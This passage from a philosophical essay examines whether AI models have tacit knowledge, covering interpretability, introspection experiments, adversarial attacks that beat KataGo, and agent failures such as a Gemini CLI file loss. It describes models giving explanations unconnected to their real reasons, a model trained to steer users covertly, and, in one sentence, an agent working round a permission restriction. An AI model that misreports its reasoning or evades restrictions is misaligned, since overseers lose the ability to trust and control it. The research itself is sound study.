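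Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, because edits at the other layers nearly always succeeded and left little variation for tracing to explain. But this success is also a problem for Budding's argument, because if researchers can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Similarly, a railway worker can send every train to the wrong city by switching the points at any of several junctions, but this doesn't show which junction normally determines their route.

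The result undermines the method of finding a causal common factor more than the idea of one. An edit that changes the answer to many prompts still shows that those prompts pass through the same place. Budding suggests that the common factor may extend over several layers, which Davies's definition allows because it doesn't require the mechanism to be compact. But the more widely a mechanism spreads, and the more it overlaps with the mechanisms for other facts, the harder it is to say that there is a single mechanism rather than many similar ones. Budding mentions this overlap as a reason for caution, because networks often use the same units for unrelated purposes.

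### Following a fact through two steps

Later work gives stronger evidence because it does not depend on a repeated name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They used a tool that breaks the model's activity into *features*, patterns that researchers can often match to a recognisable subject. Before the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features connected with Texas became active, although the prompt never mentions Texas.

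The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much closer to what Evans wanted. The intermediate state stands for Texas, it combines with a separate state for naming a capital, and replacing it with one for California changes the answer to California's capital. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so its wording can't explain the change.

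The researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that ran alongside the one through Texas. One network can therefore have both of the structures that Evans contrasted, a stored answer and a way of working it out, and use them together on the same question. Whether a model has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense may then have to be answered separately for each pattern, and some of the answers may be partial. However, the features come from a simplified substitute for the model, and the researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

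Budding's dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), examines two methods of intervening on a model's internal workings and finds that at least one of them identifies tacit knowledge, though she calls the evidence preliminary. The wider dispute is also unresolved. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), some people attribute the models' success to humanlike capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. The Dallas experiment suggests that this choice is too simple, at least for facts, because the model used both a route through Texas, which is hard to call shallow, and a shortcut, which does seem shallow.

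### Whether to call it knowledge

Even if a model meets all of Davies's conditions, one can still doubt that it *knows* anything. Philosophers first raised this doubt about people. Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that a speaker's tacit grammar does not consist of beliefs, because it is cut off from everything else the speaker thinks. Suppose a student believes that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is mistaken, and suppose the student's mind does use that rule. The student will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the tacit rule does not combine with the belief.

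Evans agreed, although he had done more than anyone to show that tacit rules could be real. He compared a rat that avoids a food after eating it and becoming sick with a person who believes the food is poisonous. The rat's state only stops it from eating the food, whereas the person's belief might lead them to throw the food away, warn a friend or murder an enemy, depending on what they want and what else they believe. Evans thought a state counts as a belief only if it can serve many different projects like this, and that tacit knowledge of grammar serves only one, understanding and producing speech.

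Language models complicate this argument because the facts they learn seem less isolated than a speaker's knowledge of grammar. A model can use the location of the Eiffel Tower to plan a trip, answer a quiz question, or write a misleading clue for a treasure hunt. If a user adds that anyone visiting the tower will need a French phrasebook, the model can combine that with what it already has about the tower's location. By Stich's and Evans's standard, this looks more like belief than like the rat's aversion.

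The Eiffel Tower is a strange example of *tacit* knowledge, because a model that can use the fact of its location so freely can also state it, as most people can. Nobody can easily state how the weights produce the answer, but the same is true of the brain of a person who knows perfectly well where the tower is. Grammar is closer to what Chomsky had in mind. Budding notes fairly robust evidence that language models represent grammatical rules, and these may fit Davies's account better than the facts Budding concentrates on. A model can also recite rules from grammar books, though its descriptions may not match its own processing.

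Researchers have also tested how well a model's facts fit together by editing one fact and then asking the model about its consequences. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) discuss such experiments in *Defining Knowledge*. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to another team, for example, the model's answers about which league he plays in and which country he lives in should change too. The editing methods of the time often failed these tests. The model's original facts may have been isolated from one another, but it is equally possible that the edits were crude and that a fact learned in training has connections an inserted one lacks.

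Fierro and colleagues also show how much the answer depends on the definition of knowledge. When questioned, Meta's language model Llama-3 correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Llama-3 therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a true belief to be consistent with all the system's other beliefs. It does know this if knowledge is justified true belief, because when asked to explain its answer it gave the right reasons and even mentioned that platypuses are unusual. The first definition seems too strict, since plenty of people would give the same three short answers, and we would not usually say that they don't know what a platypus is.

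The same researchers asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, whether language models know things now and whether they could in theory.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Models know things now: yes | 11% | 34% |
| Models know things now: no | 54% | 31% |
| Models could know in theory: yes | 24% | 55% |
| Models could know in theory: no | 33% | 21% |

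The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities in general can know things, so most of the sceptics had doubts about language models in particular. The respondents had in mind the much weaker models of 2024 or earlier. Both groups liked the definition on which knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, which means roughly that the believer reaches the truth by aiming at it. Davies's conditions do not require aiming at the truth, so a model could meet them all for a common misconception, with a single mechanism that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

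The philosopher L. A. Paul takes a more generous view in *What Does a Large Language Model Know?* (2024). She suggests that we can think of a language model as a type of mind with its own type of knowledge, and then ask how that knowledge relates to the ordinary human kind. She and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim call it *instrumental knowledge*. They argue that a model which produces appropriate outputs has inferred the structure of its task, and that this structure may reflect how things work in the real world. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't require machine knowledge to resemble human knowledge. But a long enough list of stored answers would also produce appropriate outputs, so inferring structure from outputs requires the kind of evidence that Evans and Davies asked for.

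In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply to Yildirim and Paul that a language model is a model and not an agent. Similarly, a computer model of the weather may contain everything needed to predict a storm, and its internal structure may closely match the atmosphere's, but the forecaster who uses it, not the model, knows that a storm is coming.

This is a good reason not to attribute knowledge to a set of weights just because they contain the right structure. It is less convincing when a program runs those weights in a loop, so that they choose the next action as well as predict the next word. Such an agent might look up the forecast, see that a storm is coming and move an outdoor meeting to another day. It then does the forecaster's part of the job as well as the weather model's, so being a model is not enough reason to deny that it knows about the storm.

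## Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi's slogan is that we can know more than we can tell. As a test for tacit knowledge, it requires that an agent can do something but cannot say how. An agent that moves a meeting because a storm is coming can state the fact it acted on, so little about that fact is tacit.

A chess program that outputs only moves passes the test automatically, and so does a pocket calculator. The test is more informative for language models, because they answer when people ask how they did something, and researchers can compare the answer with what happened inside the model.

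### What people can report

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters, without mentioning that a small set of rules determined which letters could follow which. He then told them that the strings had followed rules, and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. They did much better than chance but could say very little about the rules.

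Reber thought his participants had learned the rules without noticing. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau offered a simpler explanation, that participants had learned which pairs of letters appeared in the strings. People who had studied only the pairs sorted the strings nearly as well, and people can often recognise which pairs they have seen. Reber's participants might have been able to tell him more of what they knew if he had asked about pairs instead of rules.

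Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reversed Polanyi's slogan in the title of a 1977 article, "Telling more than we can know". In one study they described, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, which an onlooker could do equally well. People who cannot tell how they did something may therefore give a fluent but wrong explanation.

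Language models can do much the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples where the right answer always came first. The models tended to choose the first option but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices.

### Adding 36 and 59

A well-known case of a model misdescribing its own skill involves simple addition. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the total is near 92, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, however, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the 1.

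When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They also examined its activity in that conversation and found the same paths as before.

The last-digit mechanism used for sums also becomes active when the model predicts the year in a citation. For an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced the mechanism for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the answer changed to 1998. A single mechanism therefore serves many tasks, as Davies's conditions require, and the model does not mention it when asked how it adds. For both reasons, it is a better example of tacit knowledge than the model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is.

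Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such help. If so, the explanation and the skill have separate origins, and it would be a coincidence if they matched.

The finding rests on one fairly small model and a few examples. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, because people often take it as a request to show that the answer is right, and the schoolbook method does show that. A fairer test would be to describe several methods to the model and ask which one it used.

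### Naming a disposition

Some models can report things about themselves that nobody has told them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a disposition, such as making risky choices, without describing it. The models could describe the disposition when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that could state that its code was insecure.

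Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used the same three settings but changed each model only very slightly, in a single layer. They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The model trained on gambles named its disposition every time, and the one trained on insecure code did so 85% of the time. In the third setting, they trained a model to lead users into saying a particular word without using the word itself. When asked about that word, the model gave a fitting answer 66% of the time for "ring" and 56% for "spring".

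Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity can produce the same results without changing the weights. This suggests that the model may describe itself accurately without introspection. If training pushes the whole model towards risk, that push may affect both which gamble it picks and which word it picks when asked about its preferences.

Naming a disposition also does not explain how one does something. A cyclist who says "I have good balance" may be right, but has not said how they stay upright. So these experiments are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that models cannot tell what they know.

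### When the report catches up

A harder task is to report exactly how much weight one gives to each consideration. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a language model to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters. One might be Prometheus choosing a hotel by five attributes, including its noise level and guest rating. Each character had a hidden weight *p* for each attribute, between −100 and 100, and the right choice was the option with the higher value of

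U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where each *x* is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Prometheus gives guest rating a weight of 100 and noise a weight of −50, and the hotels are otherwise equal. A hotel with a rating of 0.8 and noise of 0.6 scores 50, and beats a silent one with a rating of 0.4, which scores 40.

The model saw only the choices, not the weights. The researchers asked it in separate conversations to state the weights, then compared its answers with the weights its choices implied. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

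| Point in training | Choices match the hidden weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point the model fits Polanyi's slogan well, because it chose correctly most of the time but could barely report what it based its choices on. Later it could report this, although none of its training had involved reporting.

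Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models and found that the later one depended on layers five or six places earlier in the network. They suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. They tested this on a smaller model with 40 layers, which could not report its weights accurately after ordinary training. When they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate, which suggests that its ability to report the weights depended partly on where they were stored.

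They also measured how far the same parts of a model contributed to both its choices and its reports. In 32 matched pairs of models, this similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlapped, so a score alone cannot establish whether a particular model reports accurately. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what the researchers call a correct confabulator, which gets the right answer through a process unconnected with its choices. They cannot explain why two small models ended up with reports opposite to their choices.

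### Privileged access

People know whether they are hungry without watching what they do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain what philosophers call *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the corresponding hypothesis that a language model, with suitable prompting, can access facts about its own processing that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour.

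Binder and colleagues devised the usual test of this. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on something not in the record of its behaviour. But not every study has found this advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with eight billion weights each to judge claims about their own behaviour, and trained each on the other's behaviour too. Each model judged claims about the other as accurately as the other did.

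Siyuan Song and colleagues reported two more negative results. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could judge their own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' stated judgements of grammar with the probabilities they give to sentences. A model's judgements fitted its own probabilities no better than they fitted those of other models. Linguists have long relied on speakers' judgements as evidence of the grammar those speakers tacitly know, but measuring a model's probabilities seems a better way to find out what grammar it has learned than asking it.

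Jack Lindsey, who worked on the Dallas experiment, tried a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity while the model was doing something else. He told the model that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so immediately, before writing anything that could have revealed it.

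In another of his experiments, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it said the word was intended. Its answer evidently depended on that earlier activity, which is more than the temperature experiments found. The experiment also shows how easily someone can make the answer wrong by altering that activity.

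Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that it is introspection. A model could succeed in Lindsey's main experiment by noticing that *something* was odd, so they added trials in which, without injecting anything, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models that had passed the original test frequently reported an injected thought in these trials too. When they added "someone has manipulated the text" as a third possible answer, one model answered at close to chance and the other mostly answered that nothing had happened.

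The models in all these experiments are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the negative results come mainly from small models, so they may not hold for better ones. But a model would need privileged access to quite a lot about itself before its skill became explicit. People, for example, have privileged access to their hunger but apparently not to the reason they picked the stockings on the right.

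### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Someone else may be able to extract knowledge that its holder cannot put into words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract from AlphaZero chess concepts that people did not already have, and to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for directions that went with particular plans of play. To keep each concept simple, they chose the direction *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values that still fitted the plan:

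minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … , subject to the constraints that tie *v* to the plan

They kept a concept only if it passed two checks. Another program that lacked the concept had to be able to learn it from examples. Activity from AlphaZero's own games also had to reconstruct the concept better than activity from human games did, which they took as a sign that the concept was new to people.

Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's intended lines of play for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

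| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and the fourth player solved just one more than before. No comparison group took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so practice or easier puzzles may account for some of the gain.

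In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop White's bishop to a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to that same square. Several moves later, in one possible continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed, and without that pawn move White would be lost. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster easily put part of the point into words, writing that the move was "clever as it provokes h6".

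Schut and colleagues taught with puzzles, as chess coaches often do, so they did not need a shared language. The players could still put some of what they learned into words. In their written comments on the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose a different one. In those cases they could state more than they could put into practice, perhaps because their older habits of judgement were still stronger.

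### Writing down what tutors do

Researchers have also used language models to try to put into words what human experts leave unsaid. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to extract expert tutors' way of thinking from 320 conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 × 9 + 2. Each conversation came with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn up from interviews with four expert tutors.

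They then gave the guides to people who had never tutored mathematics. After exclusions, 456 people took part, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the guide from the interviews the gap was 0.43, and with the guide the model drew from the conversations it was close to zero (−0.09). Novices using the model's guide therefore scored about half a point higher than those using the experts' guide. A guide the model wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the experts' guide.

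Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, but the scores make it less impressive. The advantage of the model's guide over the experts' came from the scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness could easily be chance. The model's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". Experts can surely say that a tutor should be encouraging, and their guide did, but only as one item on long lists of options. In Collins's terms this looks like relational tacit knowledge, which people leave unsaid for no deep reason.

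The scoring is also open to doubt. In a separate study where GPT-4o wrote the replies, those based on its own guide scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies. That is odd if the guide contains only what the experts know, and it suggests that the scores also reflect something else, such as explicit praise. The scores are not arbitrary, since experienced tutors' ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71). When the researchers replaced the guide with general teaching tips from a college website, the replies were about as good overall but clearly less useful. GPT-4o had therefore found something specific to teaching mathematics, though experts may be able to put it into words too.

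### By whom, to whom, and in what words

Claude could not explain how it adds, but Anthropic's researchers could, in a few simple sentences. A later model that has read their explanation may repeat it when asked, like a cyclist who has learned the formula for balance from a physics book. Its answer would not be evidence that it had noticed anything about itself, and might not even be true of it, since the later model may add differently.

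Whether someone can tell what they know also depends on who is listening. A strong player can understand the idea from the grandmaster's remark about provoking a pawn move, but someone who does not play chess cannot. Schut and colleagues chose top players partly because they thought AlphaZero's concepts might be just at the limit of what such players could understand.

Whether knowledge can be put into words also depends on the vocabulary used. Reber asked his participants for rules, when they may have known pairs of letters. People have no ready words for most directions in AlphaZero's activity, so the researchers described each new concept by its links to familiar ones. For example, one concept that a grandmaster failed to learn was associated with active rooks and *less* concern for the king's safety. This description is informative, but nobody could play the concept from it alone.

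These cases do not refute Cheng's view that rules cannot fully capture a model's abilities, since each time people drew out only part of the knowledge. But they make it hard to call any piece of knowledge untellable without saying who was supposed to tell it and to whom.

### Whether someone has to attend

A follower of Polanyi could object that all these experiments test for the wrong thing, a gap between what a system does and what it reports. Such gaps are everywhere. Digestion, for example, involves no report of how it works. In Polanyi's account, tacit knowing is personal, because someone has to attend from the clues. Without the carpenter, the hammer would still obey the laws of physics, but nothing would be a clue *to* anyone. On this view, the last-digit mechanism is like digestion because it happens inside the model without the model relying on it in Polanyi's sense.

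The objection is right that a gap between what an agent can do and what it can tell is not enough for tacit knowledge. The best reply is to say what the relation between clue and object involves, and then look for that relation in the machine. A clue has to guide the agent's response, and the agent has to be directed at what the response is about rather than at the clue. The agent should also be able to make the clue its topic, as Polanyi did when he looked again at a letter to see what language it was in.

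A stomach fails this test because it has no topic. The models that Atkinson and colleagues trained do better, because when they choose between two hotels, their topic is the hotels and the weights guide the choice. When asked about the weights, the later model can make them its topic, and there is some evidence that its report draws on the same internal source as its choices. The earlier model cannot do this, so although it has the wider gap between doing and telling, it is less like Polanyi's carpenter, who can turn their attention to their palm.

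Polanyi did not require people to feel the clues they rely on. He counted even muscle twitches that people could not feel but that silenced a noise. He could assume, though, that those people heard the noise. We cannot assume the equivalent about a language model, and asking it is little help because, as Lindsey points out, models learn from text full of people describing their inner lives. If attending to something means being conscious of it, a model could have the whole structure of tacit knowing and it would still be an open question whether there was a conscious subject who knew anything.

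## Breakdown in artificial agents

A model's account of its own skill is often unreliable, so researchers may learn more from its mistakes. An odd failure in a system that usually succeeds can show what the system had been relying on. People call this a breakdown, even though the system may continue without responding to the failure.

In this section, an *exposing failure* is a failure that shows observers what a system was relying on. In a *registered breakdown*, the system itself detects an interruption and changes how it proceeds.

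*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic where patients take numbered tickets and a screen shows 7, 9, 31, 27 and then 44. People crowd round the desk to argue, while the clinic's AI assistant keeps displaying "Triage override applied" and a list of reasons. A clerk then explains that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that ticket 10 comes after them, and everyone sits down again. The patients and the clerk experienced a breakdown and repaired it, while the assistant carried on without interruption.

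### Horses and bug reports

In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses well. They worked out which parts of each picture contributed most to its classification. In many horse pictures the important part was a corner where a photo archive had printed its name. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this mark. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer labelled the pictures as horses, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car as a horse.

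The usual accuracy test had not revealed this because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and carried the same watermark. Since one mechanism seems to have handled all the marked pictures, the classifier may even have had tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, though only of a rule about watermarks.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam reported a similar problem with language models in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). SWE-bench is a test in which models repair real faults in well-known software projects. The researchers gave models only the text of a bug report, without the project's files, and asked which file contained the fault. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in SWE-bench, but at most 53% of the time for other projects. Some of their apparent skill at finding faults was therefore probably memory of the SWE-bench projects.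 This is less damning than the watermark, since human programmers also find faults faster in projects they know. But the higher figure would mislead an employer who wants the model to work on unfamiliar code.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best programs have been stronger than any human since the late 2010s. One of them, KataGo, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search follows promising continuations. It plays at a superhuman level even when the search makes only 64 visits to positions per move.

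In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker had access to the KataGo network's output for any position but not to its weights, and KataGo did not learn during the contest. The first successful attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

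So the researchers trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home computers, it still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker played Go poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it.

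KataGo badly misjudged these positions. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrected this only one move before losing the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

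KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start and had studied it for months. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with two stones.

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained KataGo, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring.

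Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained or adapted for each version.

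| Version of the program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

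The repairs made attacks require more computation, and each worked well against the attacks used in its training. But they failed against rings of a different size or with a different arrangement of stones inside. People barely notice these variations and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

That contrast is the best evidence about what KataGo had failed to learn. A beginner who understands capture can apply it to a ring of any size, because one piece of knowledge covers every case. KataGo's training seems to have added protection case by case, much as a speaker with a list learns Evans's language one sentence at a time. Wang and colleagues also found some evidence inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in only one of them. The network's activity was fairly similar up to one of its later layers, where a few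 components responded very differently. Retraining on ring positions changed those components.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its network used a local method to judge whether a group was safe, and that this method did not extend to large groups. The vision transformer's defeats are evidence against the type of network being the cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training, because a program that plays only against itself seldom encounters these rings and never faces an opponent that plays differently.

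They also found a failure that did not involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones, apparently relying on taking one back. But the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gives the stones away even though its network receives information about which moves this rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

### Does KataGo ever have a breakdown?

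The gift attack resembles Heidegger's third disturbance, the obstacle, because the forbidden recapture interrupts KataGo in the middle of an activity. When KataGo's estimated chance of winning collapses, one could say that it has registered the change.

KataGo does not meet the last condition, though, which requires the agent to turn its attention to what it had been relying on. It chooses its next move with the same weights as before, and would give away the stones again in the next game. Shin remarked that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. A human player in that position might abandon their usual style and look for complications. KataGo's developer turned his attention to the faulty judgement of rings and tried to fix it, so the registered breakdown, if there was one, was his.

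Other programs that learn by playing themselves also have trouble when moves become unavailable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied agents that play simplified poker and some other games. An attacker removed the moves that mattered most to the agents. In the poker variants, removing these moves did between 2.2 and 4.8 times as much damage as removing moves at random, with the larger figure for the most complex variant. The agents did not recover even after more training.

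This resembles reaching for a missing hammer, except that a person could pick up a stone instead, while these agents can only choose from a fixed list of moves. Some loss of performance was therefore unavoidable, since even a perfect player does worse without its best moves.

### When a command fails

An agent built on a language model is better placed to have a registered breakdown. It may rely on a file name without checking it, after someone has renamed the file. When it tries to open the file, it receives an error message before it chooses its next action. It can then list the folder, find the new name, and continue. The error interrupts the work, and the agent turns to the name as something to correct so that the work can go on. This satisfies all four conditions, at least as far as they describe what an agent does.

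Heidegger's other disturbances also have ordinary counterparts. A search tool that starts returning nonsense is unusable. An agent that lacks permission to change a file faces an obstacle. It might ask for permission, work on something else, or look for a way round a deliberate restriction. In all three cases the agent would have registered the breakdown, so registering one is not always a sign of good judgement.

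None of this happens if the agent misses the interruption. In July 2025, Ars Technica reported that a user had asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the model went on as if it had worked. Because the folder did not exist, each move command instead renamed its file to the folder's intended name, overwriting the previous file. The agent discovered the loss only when it later looked for the files.

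The agent was relying on a folder that was not there. A carpenter whose bench was missing would almost certainly notice, because the tools would fall on the floor, but an agent that works through text finds out only if it gets a message about the problem or checks for itself. Careful agents therefore test their own results, as GPT-6 Astra did in its maze game. Current agents recover from failed commands many times during a long task and could not finish it otherwise, but they can recover only if they receive information about the failure in a form they can read.

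### Who does the noticing

Some systems detect when the model is stuck, so the model does not have to. In 2023 Noah Shinn and colleagues built Reflexion, an agent that writes itself a note about what went wrong and then tries again. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a shelf, and it eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. In one version, a rule written by the researchers stopped the attempt if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions.

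*SkillFM* (2026) also uses ALFWorld and makes the diagnosis more systematic. After a failed attempt, a language model receives the goal, the written instructions the agent followed, a record of its actions and the reason it failed. The model is prompted to look for the first "unsupported assumption, missing prerequisite, bad ordering decision, loop, or absent verification rule". It then rewrites the instructions without naming particular objects, so that the lesson will apply in other rooms.

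Heidegger thought that a disturbance brings this kind of unsupported assumption to light, and here the assumption is written down as explicit knowledge. But a carpenter pauses in the middle of the work, whereas the model looks for mistakes after the attempt is over, when someone else has judged it a failure and the prompt has specified what kinds of mistake to look for. The combined system learns from the interruption, but the agent that was acting may never have noticed it.

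### Stopping to think

Many language models can either answer at once or first write a long passage of reasoning. Writing out the reasoning looks like the deliberation of Dreyfus's expert, who copes without thinking until something goes wrong. Both processes are slower and work step by step, with later steps able to use the results of earlier ones.

Deliberation usually has a different trigger in a model than in a person. A carpenter deliberates because the hammer has failed, whereas a model often reasons at length before anything has gone wrong, because a user chose that setting or because training has made it do so for certain kinds of question. The process also changes less in a model. It produces its reasoning one token at a time with the same weights that produce its quick answers, so it doesn't switch from a wordless activity to a verbal one. A closer parallel to the carpenter's shift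 into deliberation is the point within the reasoning where a model writes "wait" and goes back over an earlier step.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether 14 models would correct mistakes placed either in the user's message or in what appeared to be the model's own unfinished answer. The models often corrected a mistake in the user's message but continued past the same mistake when it appeared to be their own. The paper reports an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the rate by 89.3%.

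The models could evidently correct these mistakes but needed something to interrupt them. Tsui supplied the interruption himself, so his experiment does not show a registered breakdown. He attributes the blind spot largely to training on polished examples, in which people seldom make a mistake and then correct it. Training that rewards correct final answers is more likely to teach models to interrupt themselves, and models trained this way showed less of the problem.

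More deliberation is of limited help if it relies on the same faulty judgement. The attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the researchers' institute, FAR.AI. With sixteen times as much search, KataGo did clearly better but still often lost to a bad player. The search follows moves that the network suggests and scores positions with the network's estimates, so it has the same blind spots. Similarly, someone who stops to think about a plan still draws on their usual sense of what is relevant, and may go over the plan several times without questioning the part that is wrong.

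### Are words present-at-hand to a transformer?

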